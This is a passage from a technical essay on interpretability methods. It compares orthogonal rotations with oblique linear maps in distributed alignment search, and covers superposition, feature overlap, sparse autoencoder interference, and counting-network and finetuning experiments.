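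The last error grows with the size of the swapped subspace. A random $k$-dimensional subspace contains on average a fraction $k/d$ of a feature's squared length. For $k = 256$ and $d = 4096$ this fraction is one sixteenth, so the swap moves a component about a quarter as long as the change in each unmodeled feature. If 50 such features each change by 1, the combined component typically has length 1.8, which is more than the change of 1 in the intended variable. This component is spread over 256 dimensions, so it may have little effect on any single reading. But if later layers use one of the unmodeled features, the swap can change the output through that feature, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the change to the intended variable.

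### What later layers can filter

In the Boolean examples, a threshold hid small errors only in the final answer. A nonlinear layer can also remove them from the variable's value. Suppose a variable is either 0 or 1, and a later layer computes the following from its reading $r$:

$$f(r) = \text{ReLU}(2r - 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(2r - 1.5) .$$

This function returns exactly 0 for readings up to 0.25 and exactly 1 for readings of 0.75 or more, so two neurons can remove any error smaller than 0.25. If errors follow a bell-shaped distribution with a typical size of 0.11, about 1% of swaps have an error large enough to get through.

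Theoretical constructions rely on such steps to compute with features in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes one by Hänni and others, which alternates between layers that combine features and layers that correct errors. Another, by Adler and Shavit, applies thresholds after every stage and can handle a number of features almost proportional to the square of the width.

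A single ReLU with a negative offset filters out small readings of absent features but passes on errors in active ones. If a variable can take any value in a range, no threshold can separate errors from real differences. In a transformer, each block adds its output to the residual stream, so filtering inside one block leaves the original error in the stream, where the next block reads it.

The $\sqrt{K/d}$ estimate assumes that positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, but they don't always. If 50 features each have an overlap of 1/64, the typical size for $d = 4096$, and all the overlaps have the same sign, the error is 0.78 instead of 0.11. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that attackers exploit this weakness. An attacker can choose an input on which many small spurious activations add up and exceed the learned offset that normally suppresses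 them. The errors then enter the next layer, where they can add up again. A swap may have a similar effect unintentionally, because it can combine features that rarely occur together in training, and the offsets may not suit such combinations.

A filter also cannot recover information that the activation has lost. In the plane, setting all three features to 1 gives an activation of zero, the same as setting them all to 0, so no later layer can distinguish these inputs. Garg and colleagues prove a related limit. For features that are either present or absent, adding an offset to a linear reading and applying an increasing function such as ReLU barely changes how many features a layer can make available, because the result still amounts to comparing a single inner product with a threshold.

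More elaborate decoders can exceed this limit. Compressed sensing methods look for the smallest set of features that explains the whole activation, and the width they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features instead of its square. Vompa notes that transformers can in principle do this search over several layers, although whether language models do so is speculative. If they do, a network could reliably use a variable that no rotation or oblique map can isolate, so a low IIA for every linear map would not show that the variable is absent.

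## How much feature directions overlap in trained models

The estimate that changing 50 features causes an error of about 11% in a 4,096-dimensional layer assumes random feature directions. If feature directions in trained models overlap less than random ones, rotations cause very little error. The error is larger if the features a researcher wants to separate are the ones that overlap most.

### Why unrelated concepts come out nearly perpendicular

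A language model's training loss doesn't determine which directions are perpendicular, so Park and colleagues proposed the causal inner product. Yet unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 are close to perpendicular even under the ordinary Euclidean inner product. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang et al., 2024) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of language, in which the next word determines the value of every concept, such as gender and language, while the context determines only some of them.

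Suppose a context leaves both gender and language open. If the context then reveals that the next word is French, the probabilities of "roi" and "reine" rise by the same factor, so the odds between them don't change. The log-odds are the inner product of the final activation $\lambda$ with the difference between the two output vectors $\gamma$. A network that has learned the correct probabilities must therefore satisfy

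$$\big(\gamma(\text{reine}) - \gamma(\text{roi})\big)^\top\big(\lambda_{\text{French}} - \lambda_{\text{open}}\big) = 0 .$$

The first vector is used to read gender from the activation, and the second is the change in the activation when the context reveals the language. The equation therefore requires the gender reading to stay the same when the language is revealed. The theorem covers only concepts that are unrelated in the simplified model, but the argument also works for correlated ones, because "roi" and "reine" are both French however strongly gender and language are correlated.

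An exact oblique swap also meets this condition, so the condition alone doesn't favor rotations. The concepts become perpendicular only if each concept's reading and writing vectors also point the same way. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent aligns these vectors in a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts and one dimension per concept, the cosine between the two vectors averaged 0.97 to 0.99. With 12 concepts and an incomplete set of words and contexts, the average fell to 0.70.

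The evidence for this alignment in LLaMA-2 is much weaker. For pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words, Jiang and colleagues compared the change in the final activation with the difference between those words' output vectors. The average cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for mismatched ones. The alignment is in the predicted direction, but 0.042 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. The cosine may be low partly because the sentences can differ in more than one concept. But alignment this weak can't explain why the concepts are nearly perpendicular, and most pairs of directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular by chance.

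*Representational Capacity* (2026) measures the cosines between tokens' input vectors in dozens of language models and finds two groups of models. In one group, mostly wider models, the cosines cluster tightly around zero, so the vectors are nearly perpendicular. In the other, mostly narrower models that use the same matrix for input and output, the average cosine is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. The paper takes such high averages as evidence that these models don't use superposition in their token vectors.

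A positive average cosine means that the vectors share a common component, and they may be nearly perpendicular once it is subtracted. Each position holds exactly one token, so the base and the source both contain the shared component. It largely cancels in a swap at that layer, so the raw cosines overstate how much overlap affects swaps.

### Overlap that helps the network

Toy models with independent features can't show how a network represents related ones, so *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto et al.) trains the same ReLU autoencoder on real text. Each input is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. The network compresses this list into a few hundred to a thousand numbers and then reconstructs it. Each word is a feature whose direction is a column of the weight matrix $W$, so no separate method is needed to find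 the directions.

Without the ReLU, the best such network projects the input onto its leading principal components. Write $Q = W^\top W$ for the matrix of inner products between word directions, and measure each word's value $x_i$ relative to its average. If the inputs vary along no more than $d$ directions, the reconstruction is exact, and

$$\sum_{j\neq i} Q_{ij}\,x_j = (1 - Q_{ii})\,x_i .$$

The left side is the interference from other words. It supplies exactly the part of $x_i$ that the word's own direction leaves out, so removing it would not improve the reconstruction. This solution also needs smaller weights. Their squares sum to $d$, compared with roughly the number of represented words if each word has its own direction of length one. Weight decay therefore favors overlap between words that occur together.

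Real text only approximately fits this description, and the trained networks used both methods. They drew on the other words in a passage to help reconstruct a word, and they used the ReLU and a negative offset to suppress false readings in similar passages that didn't contain it. "Beatles" was almost impossible to reconstruct on its own. In real passages, the network explained more than half of its variance, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out passages that contained it. The network reconstructed "Christmas" on its own as only 0.2 instead of 1, and "December" helped supply the rest.

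The names of the months formed a circle, with neighboring months closer together, and no two were perpendicular. A linear decoder still explained 98% of their variance. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder explained at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder.

Overlap depended on the network's size and training. Words clustered by meaning in 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened in 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. As the network got wider, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular sooner than those for the Roman numerals, which are rarer. The same two concepts may therefore overlap in one model and be almost perpendicular in another.

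A two-layer transformer with 768 dimensions also developed the clusters and the circle of months. Its task was to report which words had already appeared rather than to predict the next one, so the result makes similar overlaps in language models plausible but doesn't measure them.

Concepts can also form a circle or a map because their vectors encode a variable they share, such as location. A network trained to give the compass direction from one US city to another, on a dataset in which each pair of cities appeared only once, learned the cities' coordinates. A linear probe explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of held-out cities. Zeroing everything except the coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, whereas removing the coordinate directions reduced it to 22.4%. Nearby cities have similar vectors because they have similar coordinates. Swapping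 longitude doesn't require separating Seattle from Portland, so the overlap between their vectors doesn't interfere with that variable.

### Overlap confined to groups

Features may overlap because they rarely occur together, which *Spectral Superposition* calls incidental overlap. Its example is marine biology and abstract algebra, which a network can store in the same dimensions because few texts involve both. The days of the week may instead share a subspace because the network uses their order, and undoing that overlap would discard information.

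To find groups of overlapping features, the paper examines the matrix

$$F = WW^\top ,$$

which stays the same if someone renumbers the features. The eigenspaces of $F$ are perpendicular to one another. For each feature, the method calculates what share of its squared length lies in each eigenspace. In the paper's example of a hand game and a coin, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" lie 120 degrees apart in one eigenspace, a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along another, a line perpendicular to the plane.

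The paper also trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features in 16 to 512 dimensions. It measured how much of a dimension each feature uses by

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2},$$

which is 1 for a feature that is perpendicular to all the others. Each hand gesture in the example uses two thirds of a dimension and each side of the coin uses half, for a total of three. In the trained models, the total was also close to the number of available dimensions. The paper proves that if the two are exactly equal, every feature lies in a single eigenspace, and the features in each eigenspace are evenly spread.

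These models had equally important features with no built-in relations, so the groups they formed aren't evidence that networks place related concepts together. The paper also doesn't measure whether features in language models fall into separate eigenspaces. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out that when researchers strengthen or weaken one feature, they tend to attribute side effects on others to random overlap. If related features share a subspace, the side effects should depend on how the features are related in meaning, which researchers could test.

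Overlap can also depend on what later parts of the network use. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, added an attention head to the toy autoencoder. Without the head, 20 features in ten dimensions formed ten opposite pairs. They trained the head to attend to a token when one chosen feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. The two chosen features became perpendicular to the rest, which shared the remaining eight dimensions. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, the 40 features the head used also became perpendicular to the others.

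This favors rotations, because DAS looks for variables that later layers use. But the toy network could devote dimensions to a few chosen features, whereas the layers of a language model may together use far more features than there are dimensions. Franco and colleagues prove that if the features aren't evenly spread, a head trained to detect one pair of them reads feature $u$ with a vector proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}u$, where $\Sigma$ is the sum of $u_ju_j^\top$ over the features. That vector is the best linear reading vector when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. So even a network that reads a single feature may use different vectors to read and write it.

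### Effective interference

A large overlap may matter little to a network if the two features are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define a measure that takes this into account. They apply it to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Let $u_i$ be the unit direction for feature $i$ in the dictionary and $z_i \ge 0$ its value on a given input. The effective interference between features $i$ and $j$ is

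$$I_{ij} = \langle u_i, u_j\rangle\,\mathbb{E}[z_iz_j] = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is their overlap, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their values on those inputs. For example, if two features have an overlap of 0.3, are both active on 1% of inputs and have an average product of 4, the effective interference is 0.012. It is also 0.012 if they are both active on 4% of inputs with an average product of 1.

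These terms add up to the difference between the average squared length of the reconstruction and the sum of the features' separate contributions. Positive terms make the reconstruction longer and negative ones make it shorter. Costa and Tolooshams call them constructive and destructive, but a constructive term doesn't necessarily make the reconstruction more accurate.

The SAEs were trained on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. Each SAE had 16,384 features and used about 40 per token. The comparison covered four families of SAEs, which choose the active features by different rules, with five designs in each family. The table shows the results for TopK, which keeps the 40 features with the largest readings.

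| Design | Reading vector | Learned offset | Variance left unexplained (TopK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | Same as the writing vector | No | 11.8% |
| Tied with bias | Same as the writing vector | Yes | 8.6% |
| Tied with gain | Same direction, learned length | No | 9.1% |
| Tied with gain and bias | Same direction, learned length | Yes | 8.5% |
| Untied | Learned separately | No | 8.3% |

The tied design reads and writes along the same vectors, so it has the same restriction as an orthogonal swap. When overlapping features are active together, training can reduce the interference by making their directions more perpendicular. Costa and Tolooshams show that a small gradient step does this in a simplified case with two active features. In the tied SAEs, pairs that were often and strongly active together ended up close to perpendicular. Over the whole dictionary, the average squared overlap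 rose during training while the squared effective interference fell from its peak, as training separated the features that were active together and left the others overlapping.

The other designs can keep a positive overlap and correct the readings. An offset subtracts the average interference, and a shorter reading vector scales it down. In the untied SAEs, features that were often active together had noticeably positive overlaps, but the inner product of one feature's reading vector with the other's writing vector was close to zero. These SAEs had approximately learned the relation $A^\top U = I$ that an oblique swap uses. They can't satisfy it for all 16,384 features at once, because different sets of active features require different reading vectors, as with the three features in the plane.

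In the untied SAEs, the constructive and destructive terms together amounted to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, and their net contribution was about 15–25%. Publicly released SAEs that other researchers had trained for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B also had substantial effective interference.

These totals don't imply large overlaps between individual features, because 40 active features form 780 pairs. If the features were equally active and had random directions in 768 dimensions, their overlaps would have an average absolute value of 0.029. The positive and negative terms would nearly cancel, but their absolute values would add up to about 112% of the squared length. Unequal activity would reduce this figure. Random directions can't easily explain the positive net contribution, though. With 40 equally active features, a net contribution of 20% requires an average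 signed overlap of only 0.006, so the consistent sign of the overlaps is stronger evidence of structure than their size.

### How the method shapes the angles

An SAE's directions aren't necessarily the model's own feature directions. The tied and untied SAEs above were fitted to the same layer of the same model, but for features that are active together, one design gave nearly perpendicular directions and the other gave positive overlaps. The untied design reconstructs the activations better, which is some evidence for its angles, but it also has more parameters to fit them with, so the better fit doesn't prove that its angles are correct.

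The directions also varied between training runs. Costa and Tolooshams trained one set of SAEs three times, with different starting weights and orders of the training data. In the TopK family, only 8.9% of the directions from one run had a close match (cosine above 0.9) in another. The figure was 24.8% for JumpReLU, the most consistent family, and 3.1% for Matryoshka, the least consistent. The overall pattern of interference was stable across runs, so it may reflect the training method as much as the language model.

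An SAE can even create an overlap that the model doesn't have. Shi and colleagues describe how this can happen with two perpendicular features when one occurs only with the other, as "snake" occurs only with "animal". An SAE penalized for using many features can represent the pair by a single direction, $(u_{\text{animal}} + u_{\text{snake}})/\sqrt2$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction for "animal". This failure is called absorption, and the overlap it creates isn't evidence of superposition.

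Differences between averages have a similar problem. Suppose two perpendicular features are each present on half of all inputs and have a correlation of 0.4. The difference between the average activations with and without feature 1 is $u_1 + 0.4\,u_2$, and for feature 2 it is $u_2 + 0.4\,u_1$. The cosine between these directions is 0.69. Linear probes can overestimate or underestimate the overlap because they find reading vectors, whose angles may differ from those of the writing vectors. The word autoencoder avoids these problems because its features are known, but it is not a language model.

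### Consequences for swapping one variable

If a variable is perpendicular to everything else, as in the toy model with an attention head, an orthogonal swap can isolate it and an oblique map is no better. Small random overlaps also cause little error, but overlaps with a consistent sign add up. If 39 other features each have an overlap of 0.006 with the swapped one and all increase by 1 between base and source, the error is about 0.23.

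Features that are never active together have an effective interference of zero, but they can still disturb a swap. Suppose "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" have an overlap of 0.3, the base contains only algebra, and the source contains only marine biology. An orthogonal swap along the direction for marine biology gives it a value of 0.7 instead of 1, because the swap also removes algebra's contribution to the reading. In general, if the researcher draws the base and source independently, feature $j$ adds an average squared error of

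$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{E}[(x_j^{\text{source}} - x_j^{\text{base}})^2] = 2\rho_{ij}^2\,\text{Var}(x_j).$$

This error depends on how much feature $j$ varies, whether or not it occurs together with feature $i$. Low effective interference therefore doesn't guarantee that a rotation is safe. An oblique map can remove the error for some features, but the number of dimensions limits how many.

If features overlap only within groups, a rotation can still swap a whole group exactly. Swapping the plane of "rock", "paper" and "scissors" replaces the player's move and leaves the coin unchanged. No linear map can swap "rock" by itself, because the three directions span only two dimensions. In this case, the researcher gains more by choosing the right subspace dimension $k$ than by allowing oblique maps.

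Correlated features raise a different problem, because the network may rely on their overlap. In the word autoencoder, an exact swap of "Christmas" into a passage without related words would produce a reading of only about 0.2. An orthogonal swap from a passage that also mentions December would carry over part of December's contribution. This could produce a higher reading, so the less precise swap might score better on IIA. Whitening doesn't solve this either, because it can make a positive overlap between two positively correlated features negative, as in the earlier example where an overlap of 0.5 became −0.4.

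## Experiments that compare orthogonal with general linear maps

The most direct comparison of rotations with oblique maps comes from small networks that learn to count. Grant and colleagues ran DAS on these networks with a rotation and with an invertible linear map. In one task, switching from the rotation to the linear map raised the IIA from 0.37 to 0.99. But the linear maps also fitted a rival algorithm, and the family of linear maps that Grant and colleagues searched excludes almost every rotation.

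### The counting task

Each sequence starts with 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, followed by a trigger token. The network must then produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens, followed by an end token. The Multi-Object version has three kinds of demonstration token and a separate response token. In the Same-Object version, demonstration and response tokens are identical, so the network has to track whether it has passed the trigger.

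Grant and colleagues trained two standard kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, which carry a running state from one token to the next. They trained five networks of each kind on each task, all to above 99% accuracy. Then they tested three programs that solve the task:

- **Up-Down** stores one number, the Count. It rises with each demonstration token and falls with each response token, and the program stops at zero.
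- **Up-Up** stores a Demo Count and a Resp Count, which both rise, and stops when they are equal.
- **Increment-Up** stores its Progress toward a fixed total of 20. After $n$ demonstration tokens, Progress returns to zero, and each response token then adds $20/n$.

All three also store the Phase, which records whether the trigger has appeared. With four demonstration tokens, the variables take these values:

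| Tokens so far | Count | Demo Count, Resp Count | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 demonstration | 2 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| 4 demonstration | 4 | 4, 0 | 4 |
| 4 demonstration, trigger, 1 response | 3 | 4, 1 | 5 |
| 4 demonstration, trigger, 4 response | 0 | 4, 4 | 20 |

Suppose the base sequence has one demonstration token, the trigger and one response token. Its Count is 0, so the end token should come next. If the source has three demonstration tokens, swapping in its Count of 3 should make the network produce three more response tokens before it stops. Grant and colleagues fitted a separate map for each variable on 10,000 such swaps and computed IIA on other swaps. They tried swapping 16 or 64 dimensions and kept the better result.

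### What the two kinds of map achieved

| Network and variable | Multi-Object, rotation | Multi-Object, linear | Same-Object, rotation | Same-Object, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Count | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| GRU, Phase | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| GRU, Demo Count | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| GRU, Resp Count | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, Count | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
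| LSTM, Phase | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LSTM, Demo Count | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, Resp Count | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Rotations fail for Count and Phase only in the Same-Object GRUs. They reach about 0.95 in LSTMs trained on the same task, so the task alone doesn't explain the failure. In the Multi-Object networks, rotations score clearly higher for Up-Down than for Up-Up. General linear maps nearly remove this difference, and in the Same-Object GRUs they exceed 95% for the variables of both programs.

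For the Same-Object GRUs, Grant and colleagues conclude only that an invertible linear map can recover separate Count and Phase variables from the state and change them with predictable effects. They don't conclude that these networks have such variables the way the Multi-Object networks do.

Shrinking the swapped subspace to one dimension lowers the linear map's IIA for Count in the Same-Object GRUs from 0.99 to 0.68. In the Multi-Object GRUs, IIA for Count is still 0.94 but IIA for Demo Count falls to 0.76, which restores part of the preference for Up-Down. The smaller subspace doesn't restore this preference in the Multi-Object LSTMs, where IIA is 0.92 for Count and 0.91 for Demo Count.

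Increment-Up was meant to show that linear maps can't fit everything. For Progress, these maps reached 72.2% in a Multi-Object GRU and 89.4% in a Same-Object GRU, with one network tested per task. The Same-Object result is a weak negative control because the program was partly inspired by a plot of that network's states. In the plot, the states moved along a line during the demonstration phase, returned to the start of a parallel line, and then moved in the same direction at a speed that depended on the number of objects. The Multi-Object result is more convincing. During the response phase, Progress equals $20r/n$, where $r$ is the number of response tokens so far, and a linear map can't compute this ratio from $r$ and $n$.

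### Why one state can fit two programs

According to Grant and colleagues, both programs fit well because an oblique map allows one variable to be a linear combination of others, and Count equals Demo Count minus Resp Count.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a network stores the count $c$ and the original total $n$ along perpendicular unit vectors $u_c$ and $u_n$, and only $c$ affects its output. Since $c = n - r$, the same activation has two descriptions:

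$$h = c\,u_c + n\,u_n = n\,(u_c + u_n) - r\,u_c .$$

In the second description, the writing vectors for Demo Count and Resp Count are $u_c + u_n$ and $-u_c$, which are 135 degrees apart. A rotation can therefore isolate $c$ but not the two variables of Up-Up. An oblique map can isolate either $c$ or the two Up-Up variables in the same network.

A rotation can still pass some of the Up-Up swaps. Swapping along the direction of $u_c + u_n$ changes the count correctly whenever base and source have the same Resp Count, for example when both are still in the demonstration phase. This may partly explain why rotations score around 0.5 on Demo Count in the Multi-Object networks rather than close to zero.

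The example also depends on the network storing $n$ as well as $c$. Suppose the base has a Demo Count of 3 and a Resp Count of 1. Swapping in a Demo Count of 2 should leave one more response token to produce, and swapping in a Demo Count of 1 should leave none. The source's Count can be zero in both cases, if the source has already produced all its response tokens, so a network that stored only Count couldn't give the right output after both swaps. The high linear scores on Demo Count therefore suggest that the networks keep the original total, even though Up-Down doesn't need it after the trigger. They don't show that the networks use the total when they run normally.

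### Width and the size of the change

Grant and colleagues speculate that rotations work better in wider networks because the variables' subspaces are more nearly perpendicular. If so, the advantage of general linear maps should shrink as width grows. They did not test this, because they varied the width only for rotations, on Count in Multi-Object GRUs. At a width of 128, the linear map still scored higher than the rotation, 0.99 compared with 0.95.

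In a GRU of that width, the IIA of the rotation also fell fairly smoothly as the counts grew and as the base and source counts moved further apart. Overlapping directions would have this effect, because the error from writing along the wrong direction grows with the size of the change. Grant and colleagues instead suggest that the IIA fell because small counts are more common in the data used to train both the networks and the rotations. If overlap is the cause, the decline should be weaker under a general linear map, but they show how IIA varies with the counts only for the rotation.

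### A linear family that leaves out rotations

One might expect linear maps to score at least as well as rotations because every rotation is a linear map. That argument doesn't apply here. Grant and colleagues search over matrices of the form

$$X = (MM^\top + 0.1\,I)\,S,$$

where $M$ is any square matrix and $S$ is diagonal with no zeros on its diagonal. This is the product $GS$ described earlier, whose only orthogonal swaps copy individual neurons. They also have to be the first $k$ neurons, whereas a rotation can copy any $k$ by reordering the coordinates.

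The comparison is therefore between two nearly separate families of swaps. This makes the linear maps' success more surprising, because they include almost none of the swaps that rotations can make. They probably succeed because a 128-dimensional state has more dimensions than it needs to store a few counts, so many different swaps have the same effect on the output. But the improvement doesn't measure the effect of removing the perpendicularity constraint alone. The two methods also start training from different swaps. The random entries of $M$ are so small at first that $X$ is nearly diagonal, and the initial swap roughly copies the first $k$ neurons.

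The restriction also weakens the negative control. This family fits Increment-Up poorly, with a score of 72.2%, but a general invertible matrix might fit it better. A fairer comparison would learn reading vectors $A$ and writing vectors $U$ directly and combine them with Černý's formula for an oblique swap. Setting $U = A$ gives every orthogonal swap, so the rotations are a special case.

### LoReFT and DiReFT

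A comparison from finetuning seems to favor the constraint. *ReFT* (2024) adapts language models to new tasks by editing their activations while keeping the weights fixed. Its main method, LoReFT, starts from the DAS swap and replaces the source's value with a learned function of the current activation:

$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The $r$ rows of $R$ are perpendicular and have length one, while $W$ and $b$ are unconstrained. DiReFT drops the constraint on the rows and also the subtracted term:

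$$h' = h + W_2^\top(W_1h + b).$$

LoReFT had the higher average score in all nine main comparisons, which covered commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, instruction following and language understanding. The margins ranged from 0.75 to 2.0 points. An additional experiment on arithmetic changed the two features separately:

| Method | Perpendicular unit rows | Subtracted term | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
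| LoReFT | Yes | Yes | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| Rows unconstrained | No | Yes | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| No subtraction | Yes | No | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| DiReFT | No | No | 40.6 | 48.0 |

Each score is an average over three runs, with standard deviations between 0.4 and 1.2, so removing the constraint alone made no clear difference. DiReFT did worse, but it was also trained for half as many passes over the data and edited fewer layers. The other three versions shared LoReFT's settings.

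LoReFT's orthogonality constraint doesn't limit the edits it can make to an activation. Any $W_2^\top$ can be written as $R^\top C$, where $R$ has perpendicular unit rows and $C$ is an $r \times r$ matrix. Setting $W = CW_1 + R$ and replacing $b$ with $Cb$ in LoReFT then gives exactly DiReFT's edit. Conversely, LoReFT is DiReFT with $W_2 = R$ and $W_1 = W - R$, so it reads with $W - R$ and writes along $R$, which need not match. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that, for a single activation, neither method adds a new geometric type of edit. Any difference in scores must therefore come from how training proceeds or where the edits apply.

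Even a large difference would be weak evidence about alignment, because finetuning has no source input or proposed algorithm and favors any edit that improves the answers. *ReFT* suggests that its edits may work by creating new causal pathways in the model. In one experiment, a one-dimensional edit with 4,097 learned numbers, applied at one token in one layer, made LLaMA 7B reproduce the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. This is evidence of how much a small change can trigger in the model, but the text was not already present in the activation that was edited. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still treats LoReFT as a competitive baseline for steering, where such large effects are an advantage.

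### The missing test on a language model

Studies that apply DAS to language models usually keep the rotation, as Trinley and colleagues did. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses a rotation to find a single direction that controls grammatical agreement in Pythia-1b. The benchmarks in Huang and colleagues' work and in *MIB* (2025) also require perpendicular vectors. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extends DAS to swaps between two networks, including language models, but tests only rotations multiplied by a constant. No published study appears to have run DAS on a language model with and without the perpendicularity constraint while keeping everything else the same.

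A 2025 competition based on *MIB* came closest. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on two entries that extended DAS with nonlinear functions. One passed the features through a tanh function, which squeezes each value to between −1 and 1. The other added a small neural network. The scores below are IIA percentages for attributes of cities in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers and test sets.

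| Attribute | DAS | With tanh | With small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | 63 | 72 | 72 |

Neither entry tests a general linear map. According to Arad and colleagues, the small network is active only during training. Its advantage may therefore come from finding better features rather than from a more flexible swap at test time. If so, ordinary DAS training failed to find solutions that score about ten points higher, and someone comparing maps could easily mistake this training failure for a limitation of orthogonal maps.

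A proper test would use the same layers, token positions, training swaps and loss for every learned map:

| Map | Learned from swaps | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, $k$ dimensions | $k$ perpendicular vectors | Standard DAS |
| Oblique, $k$ dimensions | $k$ reading and $k$ writing vectors | Removes the constraint |
| Rotation, $2k$ dimensions | $2k$ perpendicular vectors | Has about as many free parameters as the oblique map |
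| Whitened rotation, $k$ dimensions | $k$ perpendicular vectors in whitened coordinates | Oblique, with no extra parameters learned from swaps |
| Whole-state patching | Nothing | Shows the effect of copying everything |

The oblique map should use the formula with separate $A$ and $U$ and start from the trained rotation, with $U = A$, so that it begins with the rotation's score and any change comes from further training. The rotation should get the same number of extra steps. Researchers should also report how far each oblique swap can stretch a difference, since a high score that depends on extreme stretching is less convincing.

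The test should include whole-state patching because Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, find that a trained swap can change the output more than copying the entire activation does. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it provides a reference for the size of the effect.

The attributes of cities are a suitable test case because the rotations leave room for improvement. The final scores should come from cities and sentence templates held out from training. The swaps should vary which attributes differ between base and source. If the source differs only in language, swapping the continent should have no effect. If overlap limits the rotation, its errors should grow with the changes in the variables, and the oblique map should remove most of these errors. Errors from general training problems need not follow this pattern.

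*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) gives a reason to test on unfamiliar inputs. It fits maps between the representations of different image-and-text models. More flexible maps could match their training data more closely, but orthogonal maps transferred better from images to text. The comparison involves no swaps, so it is only an analogy, but an oblique alignment map could also fit its training data more closely and transfer worse.

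The test also needs control algorithms that the model is unlikely to follow, including one whose variables are linear combinations of the proposed algorithm's variables, as with Up-Up and Up-Down. A model with random weights is another useful control, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reported an IIA above 80% on such models with nonlinear maps. If the oblique map raises IIA as much for the controls as for the proposed algorithm, the improvement isn't evidence that the rotation had been distorting the swap.

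Cases where rotations fail would also be informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in addition. Swapping the learned component produced the exact predicted answer on 1.6% of held-out problems in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The scores were also low on the problems used to choose the swap, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so overfitting isn't the main explanation. The model may not store the carry linearly at that location, or may store it in directions that overlap with other features. Fitting an oblique map there would help distinguish these possibilities.

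## How extra freedom can inflate effects and fit the wrong algorithm

An oblique map may score higher than a rotation because it corrects a real error, or because it pushes the output further than the network's own computation does. Rotations can also push the output further, but only up to a limit.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz run the network on pairs of inputs, a base and a source, whose correct next words differ. They measure the effect of a swap by how much it changes the log odds of the source's word against the base's word. They compare this with the effect of patching the whole state, which comes from the network alone.

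Let $\Delta = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the log odds, the vector whose inner product with a small change in the activation gives the change in the output. To first order, which means treating the output as linear over the range of the swap, a swap with projection $P$ has the effect $g^\top P\Delta$. If perpendicular subspaces together fill the space, their projections $P_1, P_2, \dots$ add up to the identity matrix, so

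$$g^\top P_1\Delta + g^\top P_2\Delta + \dots = g^\top\Delta .$$

The right-hand side is the effect of patching the whole state. One part can have a larger effect than this only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

Swapping along a single unit vector $v$ has the effect $(g^\top v)(v^\top\Delta)$. This is largest when $v$ bisects the angle $\theta$ between $g$ and $\Delta$. For $\theta$ below 90 degrees,

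$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The formula also holds for the average over many pairs if their gradients all lie along one line, where $\theta$ is the angle between that line and the average change. In that case, swapping more dimensions doesn't raise the maximum.

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example, the input changes only the first coordinate, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, while the output depends on both, with $g = (1, 1)$. Swapping along $(1, 0)$ copies the whole change and has an effect of 1. Swapping along the bisector, $(0.92, 0.38)$, adds $(0.85, 0.35)$ to the activation and has an effect of 1.207. Swapping along the direction perpendicular to the bisector adds $(0.15, -0.35)$ and has an effect of −0.207. The bisector has a larger effect than $(1, 0)$ but is less accurate, because swapping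 along it moves the second coordinate by 0.35 and the input doesn't change that coordinate.

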